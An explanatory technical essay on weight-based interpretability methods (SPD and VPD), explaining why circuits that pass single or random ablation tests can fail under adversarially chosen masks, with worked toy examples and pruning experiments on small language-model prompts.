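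Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD's answer for the outgoing matrix is right and that APD's was wrong because k was poorly chosen. This result is weaker evidence than the others because they were originally unsure which answer to expect. The incoming matrix is a better test, and SPD's answer there matched their prediction.

SPD also handled versions of this network that spread the neurons over several layers. With 50 neurons in two layers, it found subcomponents for each of the 100 functions in both layers. With 51 neurons in three layers, it did the same for 102 functions. APD had worked poorly with more than two layers.

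SPD's results for the multilayer networks varied with the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions tended to be slightly too large, which Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain. The researchers also had to group subcomponents into larger components themselves, which was easy only because they already knew the mechanisms.

The penalty coefficient had to be chosen with some care, although results were less sensitive to it than to k. In the one-layer network, a low value left several subcomponents active for a single function. A high value pushed importances well below 1, increased the output error and split the outgoing matrix into too many pieces. The later VPD paper attributes much of this splitting to SPD allowing masks to fall slightly below 0, which was done to keep the importance networks trainable. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the splitting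 largely disappeared when they no longer allowed negative masks.

### What a small average error leaves open

Averaging has a strong theoretical justification. If a continuous network has exactly zero expected error on an input under uniformly sampled masks, it produces the original output for that input under every permitted mask. Errors can't be negative, so they average exactly zero only if almost every mask gives zero error. Continuity rules out any exceptions. If one permitted mask gave an error of 1, all permitted masks in some small region around it would give errors above 0.5. Uniform sampling has a positive chance of landing in that region, so the average would be greater than zero.

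A trained decomposition never reaches zero average error over random masks, and a small average guarantees much less than a zero average would. If the average error is 0.01, at most 1 per cent of masks can have an error of 1 or more, but some of those errors can be very large.

The gap can grow with the number of components. Suppose n unneeded components each contribute +c or −c to the output, half of them positive and half negative, so that the contributions cancel when all are present. Under independent random masks, the mean squared error is nc²/12. The worst choice of masks keeps all the positive contributions and removes all the negative ones, which gives a squared error of n²c²/4. The worst squared error is thus 3n times the average.

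With n = 2 and c = 3, these formulas give the cancelling pair's average error of 1.5 and worst error of 9. With n = 100 and c = 0.1, the average error is only 0.08, but the worst is 25. Random sampling would practically never find the worst case, because the probability that all 100 masks land within 0.1 of their worst values is 1 in 10^100. The VPD language model has about 9,800 free subcomponents at each token position, and if they behaved like this, the worst error would be about 29,000 times the average. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows why a low average can't rule out large errors.

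Random masks can even harm performance less than the single-ablation test does. Uniform masks on unneeded components average 0.5, and with thousands of components, a draw almost never removes nearly all of them. In the VPD language model, cross-entropy was 2.84 under random masks and 2.94 in the single-ablation test.

### Masking a random subset of matrices

SPD's one-matrix loss takes a lot of compute in larger networks. The VPD language model has 24 decomposed matrices, so each set of masks would require 25 runs, one with every matrix masked and 24 with a single matrix masked. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't want to drop either loss because the two had worked better together than alone, which they attribute to the greater variety of ablations.

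VPD replaces both losses with one. For each token position in each text, it draws a number from 1 to 24, picks that many matrices at random and masks only those. The combined loss requires one masked run, the same as the all-matrix loss alone.

That run can also include ablations that SPD never used. SPD masked either one matrix or all 24, which gives 25 possible selections. VPD can mask any of the 16,777,215 non-empty subsets, such as two matrices in one layer or every matrix except one. VPD draws the number of matrices first, which keeps very small and very large subsets common. If it draws each number from 1 to 24 equally often, it masks exactly one matrix 1 time in 24. Flipping a fair coin for each matrix would mask exactly one about 1.4 times in a million.

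The subcomponents inside the chosen matrices still get independent random masks, so harmful combinations among thousands of them remain very hard to find. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this loss was enough for many toy networks. But when language models were decomposed without an adversary in training, some permitted masks made the output worse than random.

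## Every permitted removal: the worst-case view

A decomposition with such masks breaks the requirement that Bushnaq and colleagues set for VPD, which allows no exceptions:

for every r, f(x | W′₁(r), …, W′₂₄(r)) ≈ f(x | W₁, …, W₂₄)

Here W₁ to W₂₄ are the language model's 24 weight matrices. Each r value, called a source, belongs to one subcomponent or remainder at one token position. A text of 512 tokens has about 20 million sources, and each can take any value from 0 to 1 independently. The output must match at every position in the text. Attention carries information forward, so removing a subcomponent at an early token can change the prediction at a much later one.

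They also state the requirement in words: "every subset of components that includes the causally important components should be sufficient". The formula is slightly stricter because a mask can keep part of a component, while a subset either includes it or leaves it out. The earlier component with output 1 + 4m(1 − m) satisfies the wording but not the formula, since its output is 1 at m = 0 and m = 1 but 2 at m = 0.5. They don't specify in either version how close "≈" has to be.

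### Why explanations should add up

Bushnaq and colleagues want such a strict rule so that researchers can combine explanations. Suppose the components in a set S₁ explain how a model closes a bracket on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain how it chooses a pronoun on input x₂. An account of both behaviours would use the union S₁ ∪ S₂, which contains every component in either set. It should still produce the right output on each input. If θ(S) stands for the sum of the components in S, this means that

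f(x₁ | θ(S₁)) ≈ f(x₁ | θ(S₁ ∪ S₂))

f(x₂ | θ(S₂)) ≈ f(x₂ | θ(S₁ ∪ S₂))

Both lines follow from the requirement. On x₁, the components in S₁ have a causal importance of 1 and all others have 0, so the first line takes three steps:

1. Set r = 0 for every component outside S₁. The network now runs on θ(S₁), and its output must be close to the original's.
2. Set r = 1 for the components that are in S₂ but not in S₁, and keep r = 0 for the rest. The network now runs on θ(S₁ ∪ S₂). These masks are also permitted, so this output must be close to the original's too.
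3. If both outputs lie within a distance ε of the original, they lie within 2ε of each other.

Swapping the two inputs gives the second line. The argument works for any number of inputs, and the errors don't build up. Merging a thousand sets still gives a permitted mask on x₁, so the output there stays within ε of the original.

The single-ablation test does not guarantee this. If x₁ is the input with the cancelling pair, S₁ would contain neither component. Suppose x₂ requires the first component but not the second. The union then contains only the first, so on x₁ it gives a = 1, b = 0 and an output of 4 instead of 1, even though each explanation works on its own input.

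This argument relies on only part of the requirement, namely masks of 0 and 1 whose only extra components are those necessary for other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future adversary could concentrate on masks like these. They also use the requirement to exclude a decomposition that memorises one component per input. In the long term, they hope to merge explanations of single inputs into explanations of narrow behaviours, then broader ones, and eventually the whole network. They are not sure that their current decomposition is robust enough for this.

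### How the adversary searches

Training a network normally means using gradients to reduce an error. VPD's adversary uses them to increase one, and it changes only the sources. The method, projected gradient ascent, repeats four steps:

1. Run the masked network with the current sources and measure the KL divergence between its output and the original's.
2. Compute how quickly the divergence would change with each source. A single backward pass gives the answer for all of them.
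3. Move every source a short way in the direction that increases the divergence.
4. Clamp the sources: reset any value above 1 to 1, and any value below 0 to 0.

Without clamping, the search could double a subcomponent's strength or reverse its sign, and the requirement doesn't cover such changes. Needed subcomponents are safe because the mask is m = g + (1 − g)r. Raising r by 0.1 raises the mask by 0.1 if g = 0, by 0.05 if g = 0.5, and not at all if g = 1. The adversary also controls the masks on the remainders.

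The cancelling pair shows how fast this can be. Its squared error is 9(a − b)², so the gradient is 18(a − b) for a and −18(a − b) for b. Each update below moves the masks by 0.1 times the gradient.

| Update | a | b | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| First | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The second update would have taken a to 1.61 and b to −0.51, but clamping stops them at 1 and 0, where the error is at its maximum. The same approach works on the earlier example with 100 small contributions, where random sampling fails. The gradient gives each mask its own direction, so the search can raise the masks on all the positive contributions and lower the masks on all the negative ones at once.

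A gradient search can also miss a failure completely. If it started at a = b = 0.5, the gradient would be zero, so the masks would never change and the search would find no error.

### Training against the adversary

VPD alternates between training the adversary and training the decomposition. The adversary searches for harmful masks, and the decomposition then changes to reduce the harm. The importance predictor can raise g for the subcomponents involved, which narrows the range of permitted masks, or the subcomponents can change so that removing them matters less. Raising g increases the minimality penalty, so training favours changing the subcomponents where possible.

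A thorough search at every training step would be slow, since each update needs another run of the network. VPD saves time by using persistent sources, which carry over from one step to the next even though the texts change. A training batch has 64 slots, each holding a 512-token text, and every position in every slot has its own sources.

The adversary makes three updates per training step. The first two change only the sources. The third uses the same run as the update to the decomposition, and the gradients from that run move the sources towards a higher error and the decomposition towards a lower one.

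So few updates can work because the sources persist between training steps. The optimizer, Adam, usually changes a value by roughly the learning rate, here 0.01, at each update. The three updates in one training step would move a source only about 0.03 from a fresh start at 0.5, but a persistent source can reach 0 or 1 in about 17 steps. Because the texts keep changing, the sources also cannot settle on masks that harm only one text.

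The disadvantage is that a persistent adversary could become trapped. Suppose that a mask m changes a network's output by

10(1 − m)(m − 0.1)

The change is 0 when the component is intact, −1 when it is fully removed (m = 0) and about +2 at m = 0.55. If the adversary starts at m = 0, the squared error is 1. Increasing m slightly would reduce the error, and clamping prevents m from decreasing, so the search stays at m = 0 and never reaches the error of 4.1 at m = 0.55. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the possibility that training could push the adversary into a position like this, which would make the adversarial loss useless.

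For evaluation, they therefore start each batch with fresh sources, share one set among all its texts, and make more updates. As a rough guide, they keep the number of updates times the learning rate near 2 (for example, 20 updates at 0.1), which is enough for a source to cross the whole range from 0 to 1.

At the final training step, the persistent adversary produced a KL divergence of 0.57, while the fresh one produced 0.93 in evaluation. Such a gap would be expected if the persistent adversary were missing some harmful masks, but it doesn't prove this, because in training the masks apply to only a random selection of the matrices in each run.

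### The five losses

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

L = β₁ L(adversarial) + β₂ L(random) + β₃ L(importance) + β₄ L(frequency) + β₅ L(remainder)

| Loss | What it penalises | What it is for | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | KL divergence under the adversary's masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Random | KL divergence under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
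| Importance | Every causal importance above zero | Minimality | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that many positions need | Simplicity | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The mean squared size of Δ | Parameter-faithfulness | 10,000,000 |

The losses have very different scales, so the sizes of their coefficients don't reflect their relative importance. At the end of training, Δ had a mean squared size of only 0.0000024, but after weighting it made up about 24 of the total loss of 24.6. Bushnaq and colleagues report that results are not very sensitive to the coefficient on Δ. The importance coefficient needs much more careful tuning, because the output gets worse if it is too high and too many subcomponents count as needed if it is too low.

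In principle, the adversarial loss covers everything the random loss does, since no random mask can do more damage than the worst mask. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random loss mainly because it prevents training from stalling early on. Training probably stalls without it because an adversary can ruin the output of a half-trained decomposition almost regardless of small improvements, so the adversarial loss gives little guidance at that stage. The random loss also stops training from sacrificing typical performance to improve the worst case.

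The importance penalty sums g^p as in SPD, but p now falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at p = 2 and about 0.4 at p = 0.4. The penalty on small importances is therefore slight at first, which makes training easier, and later grows large enough to push many of them to zero.

The frequency penalty deals with unrelated mechanisms that share one subcomponent. If s is the sum of g^p for a subcomponent over all positions in a batch, its penalty is proportional to

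s log₂(1 + s)

Suppose a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at eight positions, four for one mechanism and four for another. The importance penalty is 8 whether the two mechanisms stay together or split into separate subcomponents. The frequency term is 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4, if they stay together, and 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 18.6, if they split, so splitting gives a lower combined penalty.

None of the five losses uses the single-ablation test. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training on it would easily produce a nearly perfect score, but that this would not be evidence that the decomposition had captured more of the computation.

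### The language model that VPD decomposed

VPD decomposes six matrices in each of the language model's four layers, four in the attention block and two in the MLP block. It does not decompose the embedding tables that convert tokens to activations and back, which contain all but about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, then ran VPD for 400,000 steps on the same data.

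Each layer started with 9,728 subcomponents. In the table, a subcomponent counts as alive if its average causal importance at the end of training exceeds one millionth.

| Layer | Alive | L0 | L0 as a share of alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

An L0 of 205 comes to between eight and nine subcomponents per matrix. Matrices in this model can have a rank of up to 768, and a rank-768 matrix takes at least 768 rank-one pieces to write out in full. If the importances are right, the model uses only a small part of each matrix at each token.

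VPD predicts the importances with a single eight-layer transformer, whereas SPD uses tiny predictors. The transformer reads the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. The predictor only limits how far each mask may fall and adds nothing to the output directly, but it can use a lot of context to set those limits.

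### Searching for failures and proving there are none

A single harmful mask shows that a decomposition violates the requirement, but a search that finds none may have missed one, as with the cancelling pair at a = b. Proving that no harmful mask exists requires an upper bound on the error over the whole permitted range.

Software called a neural network verifier can calculate such limits. The simplest approach starts with the range of each input and works out the range of every later value. The resulting limits always contain the true values but can be too wide. For the expression 1 + a − a, with a between 0 and 1, a calculation that treats the two a's separately gives a range from 0 to 2, although the answer is always 1. If the verifier splits the range of a in half and handles each half separately, each result has a width of 1. Further splits narrow the results more but take more time.

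Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to prove that circuits are faithful over a continuous set of replacement values. They replaced activations rather than masking weights, and required the circuit's output on an image to stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's whenever the parts outside the circuit take the values produced by any image in a chosen neighbourhood. VPD's range runs from zero to a component's actual contribution, and in general neither range contains the other.

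To check the condition, they join two copies of the network. One copy runs in full on a nearby image and passes its activations for the parts outside the circuit to the other copy, which uses them while processing the original image. The verifier then bounds the difference in output over all nearby images at once. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can prove that the condition still holds.

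They compared the results with circuits that the same search found using zero or mean ablation. Each circuit covers three images. The percentages are the share of zero- and mean-ablation circuits that met the condition over the full range of replacement values.

| Images | Parts in network | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Parts in proven circuit | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
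| Small photographs | 72 filters | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

Roughly half of the ordinary circuits therefore fail somewhere in the range, even though each passed a test with one fixed replacement. The proven circuits are about the same size as the ordinary ones, so the guarantee requires extra computing time more than extra parts. But neither kind simplifies these networks much. For the photographs, the proven circuits keep 91% of the filters.

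Stronger guarantees can also make circuits larger. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues required circuits to match the network on every image within a certain distance of the originals. When they increased that distance tenfold, the average circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

Their theory is relevant to the rule that any set containing the needed components must suffice. They call a test monotonic if adding parts to a passing circuit can never make it fail. They prove that their test is monotonic if the replacement values come from at least as wide a range of images as the test images do, and if the removed parts can take values from different images in any combination. When a part joins the circuit, it takes its true value instead of a replacement. That value was one of the possible replacements, so the proof for the smaller circuit already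 covered it.

The condition about combinations is essential. For example, suppose a network has three parts and outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, so the first two parts cancel. If those two parts are replaced with their values on the same other input z, they still cancel, and the third part alone passes. Adding the first part back gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(z) + x, which is usually wrong. If the replacements can come from different inputs, the third part alone also fails, and the circuit has to include the cancelling parts. VPD has the same effect because it gives every subcomponent an independent mask. The proofs in the table take all their replacements from one image at a time, so in this respect they establish less than VPD requires.

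Monotonicity also removes the earlier disagreement between ACDC, which keeps a cancelling pair, and a learned mask, which drops it. Under a monotonic test, if no single part can be removed, no group of parts can be removed either, so searching one part at a time doesn't miss groups that could be removed together.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers another kind of guarantee, which concerns the data used to find a circuit. It uses randomised smoothing, which takes the most common result over many randomly altered versions of an input. This certifies that the decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. A circuit with this guarantee could still give the wrong output when a removed component takes an unusual value.

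Proofs of faithfulness currently exist only for very small networks. The digit classifier has 10,479 parameters, and the layer sizes of the others imply at most about 270,000, roughly a hundredth of the number VPD decomposed. Exact verification is NP-hard even for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Hadad and colleagues expect their approach to work on larger networks as verifiers improve. Until then, any claim about the worst case in a language model depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for it.

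## What single and random removals fail to detect

An adversary makes training slower, and even a long search can miss a harmful mask. It is still useful because it can reject bad decompositions that pass faster tests. Decompositions can pass the single-ablation test even when they have nothing to do with how the network works. Random masks expose many of these, but they can miss combinations of removals that ruin a language model's output.

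### A decomposition that memorises its inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the single-ablation test with a deliberately useless decomposition. For every training input x, one invents a component θₓ that gives the right output on that input:

f(x | θₓ) = f(x | θ)

Here θ stands for all the original weights. Each invented component has a causal importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on every other. One last component equals θ minus the sum of the invented ones, and its importance is 0 everywhere. The components therefore add up exactly to θ, and each input needs only one of them.

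This is a lookup table. One can build it from the network's inputs and outputs alone, so it can't explain how the network computes anything.

A network with two parameters shows how the table passes one test and fails another. The network computes 2x + 1, with a weight of 2 and a constant of 1. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, which give outputs of 3, 5 and 7. Component A has a weight of 0 and a constant of 3, B has 0 and 5, and C has 0 and 7. The components must sum to the network's parameters, so the last one, D, has a weight of 2 and a constant of −14. On the input 1, only A has an importance of 1.

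| Components kept | Weight | Constant | Output on the input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B, C and D | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| A and D | 2 | −11 | −9 |

The single-ablation test checks only the first row, where the output is correct. The second row is the intact network. B, C and D may each be on or off, so the last three rows are also permitted, but their outputs are all wrong. Random masks easily detect the problem, with a mean squared error of about 18, and the worst masks give an error of 144. The table also doesn't work for new inputs. For example, the input 4 should give 9, but no component exists for it.

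Minimality does not exclude the lookup table. It favours it, since no decomposition can manage with fewer than one component per input. Nor does it help to restrict the pieces to rank one. If x is the list of activations entering a matrix W, the rank-one piece

P = (Wx)xᵀ / (xᵀx)

gives Px = Wx, which is exactly what the whole matrix would have produced. One such piece for each of the language model's 24 matrices would reproduce its output with 24 subcomponents per token position. VPD needs 205 on average.

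A complete table is impossible in practice for that model, because VPD trained on about 13 billion token positions and had only 38,912 subcomponents. But a decomposition fitted to a handful of examples could memorise them, and a larger decomposition could use its spare capacity to memorise in part.

### Mechanisms split into narrow copies

The smaller-scale version splits a real mechanism too finely. Suppose part of a network passes on a two-dimensional vector unchanged. Two rank-one pieces are enough, one for each axis. But if the training data contain only vectors at angles of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, a decomposition could instead use four pieces, each of which copies vectors at one of these angles. It would mark only the matching piece as needed, so every input would need one piece. With the two original pieces, vectors at 45 and 135 degrees would need both, for an average of 1.5 per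 input, so the four-piece decomposition scores better on minimality.

The output is always right when only the matching piece is switched on. But on the input (1, 0), the 45-degree piece also responds, because the two directions overlap. Switching it back on changes the output to (1.5, 0.5), which is 58 per cent too long and 18 degrees off. Switching on all four pieces gives (2, 0). The four pieces add up to twice the original mechanism, so the decomposition also needs some never-used pieces to subtract the excess. These cannot make the decomposition faithful, because a permitted mask may remove them.

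Bushnaq and colleagues give the same argument for why VPD should avoid feature splitting, and they compared VPD with transcoders, which have no such protection. A transcoder replaces part of a network, usually an MLP block, with a much wider layer. This layer learns to reproduce the block's output while using only a few of its units, called latents, on each token. Inactive latents contribute nothing, and training never switches them back on, so a transcoder can replace one broad latent with several narrow ones without penalty.

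VPD was trained with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of the main decomposition. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and output error also stayed about the same, so the extra subcomponents seem to have gone unused. The figure of 9,972 for the main decomposition comes from a different criterion, based on average causal importance.

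In the transcoders, by contrast, nearly all the latents were alive at dictionary sizes (total numbers of latents) of both about 4,000 and about 32,000. This held for transcoders that replace one layer at a time and for cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several layers. Growth alone doesn't prove splitting, because a larger dictionary might find more of the network's real features. But in a comparison of smaller and larger versions, 57.0% of transcoder latents had several matches in the larger version, compared with only 2.7% of VPD subcomponents.

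These results support testing combinations of removals, but they don't show that an adversary is needed to choose them. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same resistance to splitting in every model they decomposed with SPD, which uses only random masks. In both the lookup table and the four-piece example, a large share of the permitted masks give a wrong output, so a few random draws are enough to find one.

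### Training with the importances as masks

Even researchers who use random masks disagree about whether to also train on the single-ablation test. Christensen and Smith do so when they extend SPD to small transformers. Alongside the random masks, they run the network with every mask set to its causal importance, the lowest value the rule allows. Random masks give a different error on each draw, even if the importances haven't changed. Fixed masks remove this noise, and they report that this helps training converge.

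They first decomposed a two-layer transformer trained on a copying task. A special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict which of 128 tokens followed it the first time. In the known solution, one attention layer records which token came after the special token, and the next uses that record to find the right token and copy it. SPD recovered this solution, using one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of the copied token.

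With the importances as masks, the output error was about 0.0001, but the first layer's attention patterns had a KL divergence of 0.385. The output error did not reflect this difference, much of which may be harmless because only a few positions matter for the task.

Their second experiment came closer to the conditions for a lookup table, because they decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and the other linking Tiger Woods to golf. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, new computation can form during training in components that the examples leave unused. If the new circuit is smaller than the model's own, it does better on minimality, and researchers end up interpreting a circuit that the model never contained.

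They fix this by masking only a random selection of layers at a time, both with random masks and with the importances as masks. The remaining layers keep their original weights, so the other parts of an invented circuit may be missing. The resulting decomposition had 96 active subcomponents.

They also checked three of these components in the original model, a stronger test than reproducing the two outputs. All three were in the first MLP block, two for parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one for "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original weights sharply reduced the probability of the right sport for the corresponding athlete but had little effect on other examples. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. An invented component would not be expected to match the original weights so selectively.

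Bushnaq and colleagues do not train on such a loss because they think a nearly perfect score is too easy to reach to be strong evidence. Without that training, their language model had a cross-entropy of 2.99 when the importances were used as masks, compared with 2.71 for the original model.

The two positions can be reconciled. Setting every mask to its component's importance is a permitted choice that random draws almost never come close to, so adding it to training covers a real part of the requirement. It does no obvious harm as long as random masks continue to penalise lookup tables and narrow copies. Using it alone is risky, as is treating a low error on it as evidence of faithfulness afterwards. On the cancelling pair, for instance, this loss is zero whatever importance the two components share, so it never pushes training to assign them high importance.

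Cao and colleagues go further than Christensen and Smith. In their method, each component is either fully on or fully off at a given token, and the active ones have to reproduce the output of a single weight matrix. Training never switches the inactive ones back on. They also tried adding VPD's weight-sum and ablation losses, but left them out after finding mixed or negative effects.

That seriously challenges the idea that such losses are always worth including, especially since their method works on models with billions of parameters. However, their main experiments measure how easy components are to interpret, how much they overlap and how well they support editing. A copy that responds to only one kind of input could do well on the first two measures, so good results on them do not rule out the splitting that the ablation losses are meant to prevent.

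### Pruning a model down to one word

An adversary is justified only if random masks miss some failures. One such failure is the worse-than-random output of language models decomposed without an adversary. Random guessing, with equal probability on all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary, would give a cross-entropy of 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues say they had underestimated how much the worst case mattered.

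These runs show that training with random masks leaves serious failures. Adversarial training may not remove them all, because a long enough search also breaks the decomposition that VPD produced.

A second experiment makes the problem easier to see. On "The princess lost her crown", the language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find which subcomponents produce this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the VPD subcomponents fixed and learned new causal importances for this prompt, minimizing the number of subcomponents marked as needed while keeping "her" likely. They repeated this with different kinds of masks and drew the remaining subcomponents as a graph showing how strongly each influences the others.

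The kind of mask made a very large difference, so an adversary was still needed even though the subcomponents were fixed and training had far less freedom to produce a spurious explanation. The last three columns give the probability of "her" when the pruned model runs under each kind of mask.

| Masks used for pruning | Subcomponents kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
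|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances themselves | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-subcomponent graph looks better than the full model on the first two tests, because the pruning rewarded only the probability of "her". The graph is also simple to explain. Four subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", using the first layer's MLP block and the fourth layer's attention. The other two, in the third layer's MLP block, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

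This graph fails almost completely under attack. The six subcomponents can raise the probability of "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else. If those parts are all absent, nothing competes with "her", and if they are all at random strengths, they apparently still balance one another well enough. An adversary can instead keep the parts that favour other words and remove the parts that suppress them.

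Pruning with random masks did not produce a more robust graph. It kept 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" still fell below 0.0005 under an attack that updated the masks only four times. This is the clearest evidence that the average-case test can miss a failure that the worst-case test finds.

The 150-subcomponent graph had an advantage in this comparison because its pruning had already included attacks of this kind. The penalty on importances during pruning also differed, from 1.0 for the smallest graph to 0.09 for the largest, which probably accounts for some of the difference in size. Even the largest graph fell from 1.000 to 0.443, so Bushnaq and colleagues do not regard it as a complete account of the prediction.

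Results were similar for "The prince lost his crown". Adversarial pruning kept 160 subcomponents, which gave "his" a probability of 0.383 under attack, compared with 0.512 in the original model. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 also appeared in this graph at the same positions. This overlap suggests that the larger graphs contain some subcomponents the model reuses across prompts and others specific to each prompt.

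### A deletion that can be checked against the original

Someone who prefers the single-ablation test could object that this experiment is circular. A graph pruned without an adversary fails against one, but the original model never runs under adversarial masks. A bracket-closing experiment makes a fairer comparison by using each version of the model to predict something that can be checked in the original.

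On the prompt "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". This prediction requires information about the opening bracket three tokens earlier. Adversarial pruning kept 158 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues then deleted the subcomponents through which the second layer's attention writes its output at "v", both in the original model and in the pruned version, which they ran under two kinds of masks.

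| Model | Probability of the closing bracket after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.015 |
| Pruned, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| Pruned, importances as masks | About 1.000 |

The original model depends heavily on this attention layer, but deleting the layer appears to do no harm when the importances are used as masks. A researcher who relied on that run would wrongly conclude that the layer was irrelevant to the original model.

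The close match between 0.015 and 0.021 may be partly coincidence, because adversarial masks lower the probability even without a deletion. That caveat doesn't apply to the mistaken result in the last row, which comes from a permitted mask on the same 158 subcomponents and contradicts the real model's behavior.

Bushnaq and colleagues also pruned this prompt using the importances as masks, which left only 14 subcomponents. The closing bracket was still the top prediction under those masks, but the graph failed completely under attack. The main path they trace through it carries the bracket's identity through the third layer's attention. Deleting that layer's attention output at "v" in the original model lowered the closing bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.02, and the model began to favour other kinds of bracket. So the small graph correctly identifies one necessary step, but the path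 leaves out the second layer's attention, which is just as necessary.

Different penalty settings are unlikely to explain why this graph is so much smaller. The 14-subcomponent graph used a penalty of 0.1. Adversarial pruning with the same penalty kept 162 subcomponents for a closely related prediction, a closing bracket straight after "u".

### What the small graph still explains

None of this shows that the six subcomponents in the princess example are spurious. They are sufficient to produce "her", as Bushnaq and colleagues accept. They also correspond almost exactly to the strongest influences in the two main pathways of the 150-subcomponent graph, so the stricter method found the same core and added more subcomponents.

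Two further results suggest that this core is real. Deleting one of its subcomponents, in the fourth layer's attention output, from the full model changes the top prediction from "her" to "his". Running the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the small prince graph also makes the model predict "his". The small graphs therefore identify parts that determine the pronoun's gender, and six subcomponents may explain why the model chose "her" over "his" better than 150 do.

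The princess graph also works on "The lady lost her crown", a prompt it was not fitted to. The same six subcomponents at the same positions predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, which would not be expected from a lookup table for the original prompt. But under random masks the probability drops to 0.275, compared with 0.969 under random masks on the original prompt. The path from a female noun to a female pronoun therefore generalizes, but the claim that everything else can be removed in any combination fails on the new prompt.

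The disagreement is therefore about which conclusions a small graph supports. It can show one way the model's parts can produce an output, but it cannot support the claim that the other parts play no role, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if someone edited or deleted those parts.

### Do other circuits fail in the same way?

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the problem affects any method that finds subnetworks by masking without an adversary, which would include much of the literature. They did not attack circuits found by those methods, and there are reasons to expect different results. They fitted masks for thousands of subcomponents to a single prompt, whereas circuit researchers usually fit masks to many examples of a task. A circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks also gives an adversary far fewer parts to combine.

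The closest tests by other groups change what replaces the removed parts, or change the input, instead of attacking weight masks. Hadad and colleagues did both on small image classifiers. They found that about half of ordinary circuits failed somewhere in a range of replacement values. They also held the removed parts at zero and varied the image slightly. The share of circuits that stayed close to the full network for every nearby image was 46.5% for small photographs, 27.6% for traffic signs, 19.2% for handwritten digits and 9.5% for airport runways. Circuits that a verifier had proved stable were only 2% to 26% larger on average. A search that checks a few sampled points can therefore miss a much more reliable circuit that is only a little larger.

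In language models, Gao and colleagues tested their own circuits from sparse transformers with causal scrubbing. One of its two conditions alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and they say that their circuits do not perform well on the full test. The circuits still led to a correct and surprising prediction about nested brackets, which shows that a circuit can yield such a prediction while leaving out part of what the model does.

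They also give an example of an easier test, activation patching, missing a whole part of a circuit. Activation patching swaps activations between two paired prompts to see which activations affect the answer. In one of their coding tasks, both prompts use the same variable name. Swapping activations leaves that name unchanged, so the test cannot detect the part of the circuit that copies it. Scores on this test were easier to improve, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying as explanations.

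*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that scores can fall sharply when the replacement rule changes. Its circuits rely on interchange ablation, which fills each removed connection with the activation from an altered version of the prompt. One task uses docstrings, the descriptions that programmers attach to functions. Under mean ablation, circuits for this task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that still scored well under other rules had generally kept most of the model's connections, which fits the idea that smaller circuits depend more on the conditions used to find them.

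In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of connections of the same size, which is evidence that such circuits are far from arbitrary. But this is a weak test, because a circuit could easily outperform random sets while still depending on a favourable choice of replacement values. The same paper treats performance under resample ablation as an upper limit on what a circuit can do alone.

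These results make the wider doubt plausible without confirming it. Many circuits fail when conditions change, but these tests don't show that they fail as completely as the six-subcomponent graph did, or that only adversarial testing can reveal the failures.

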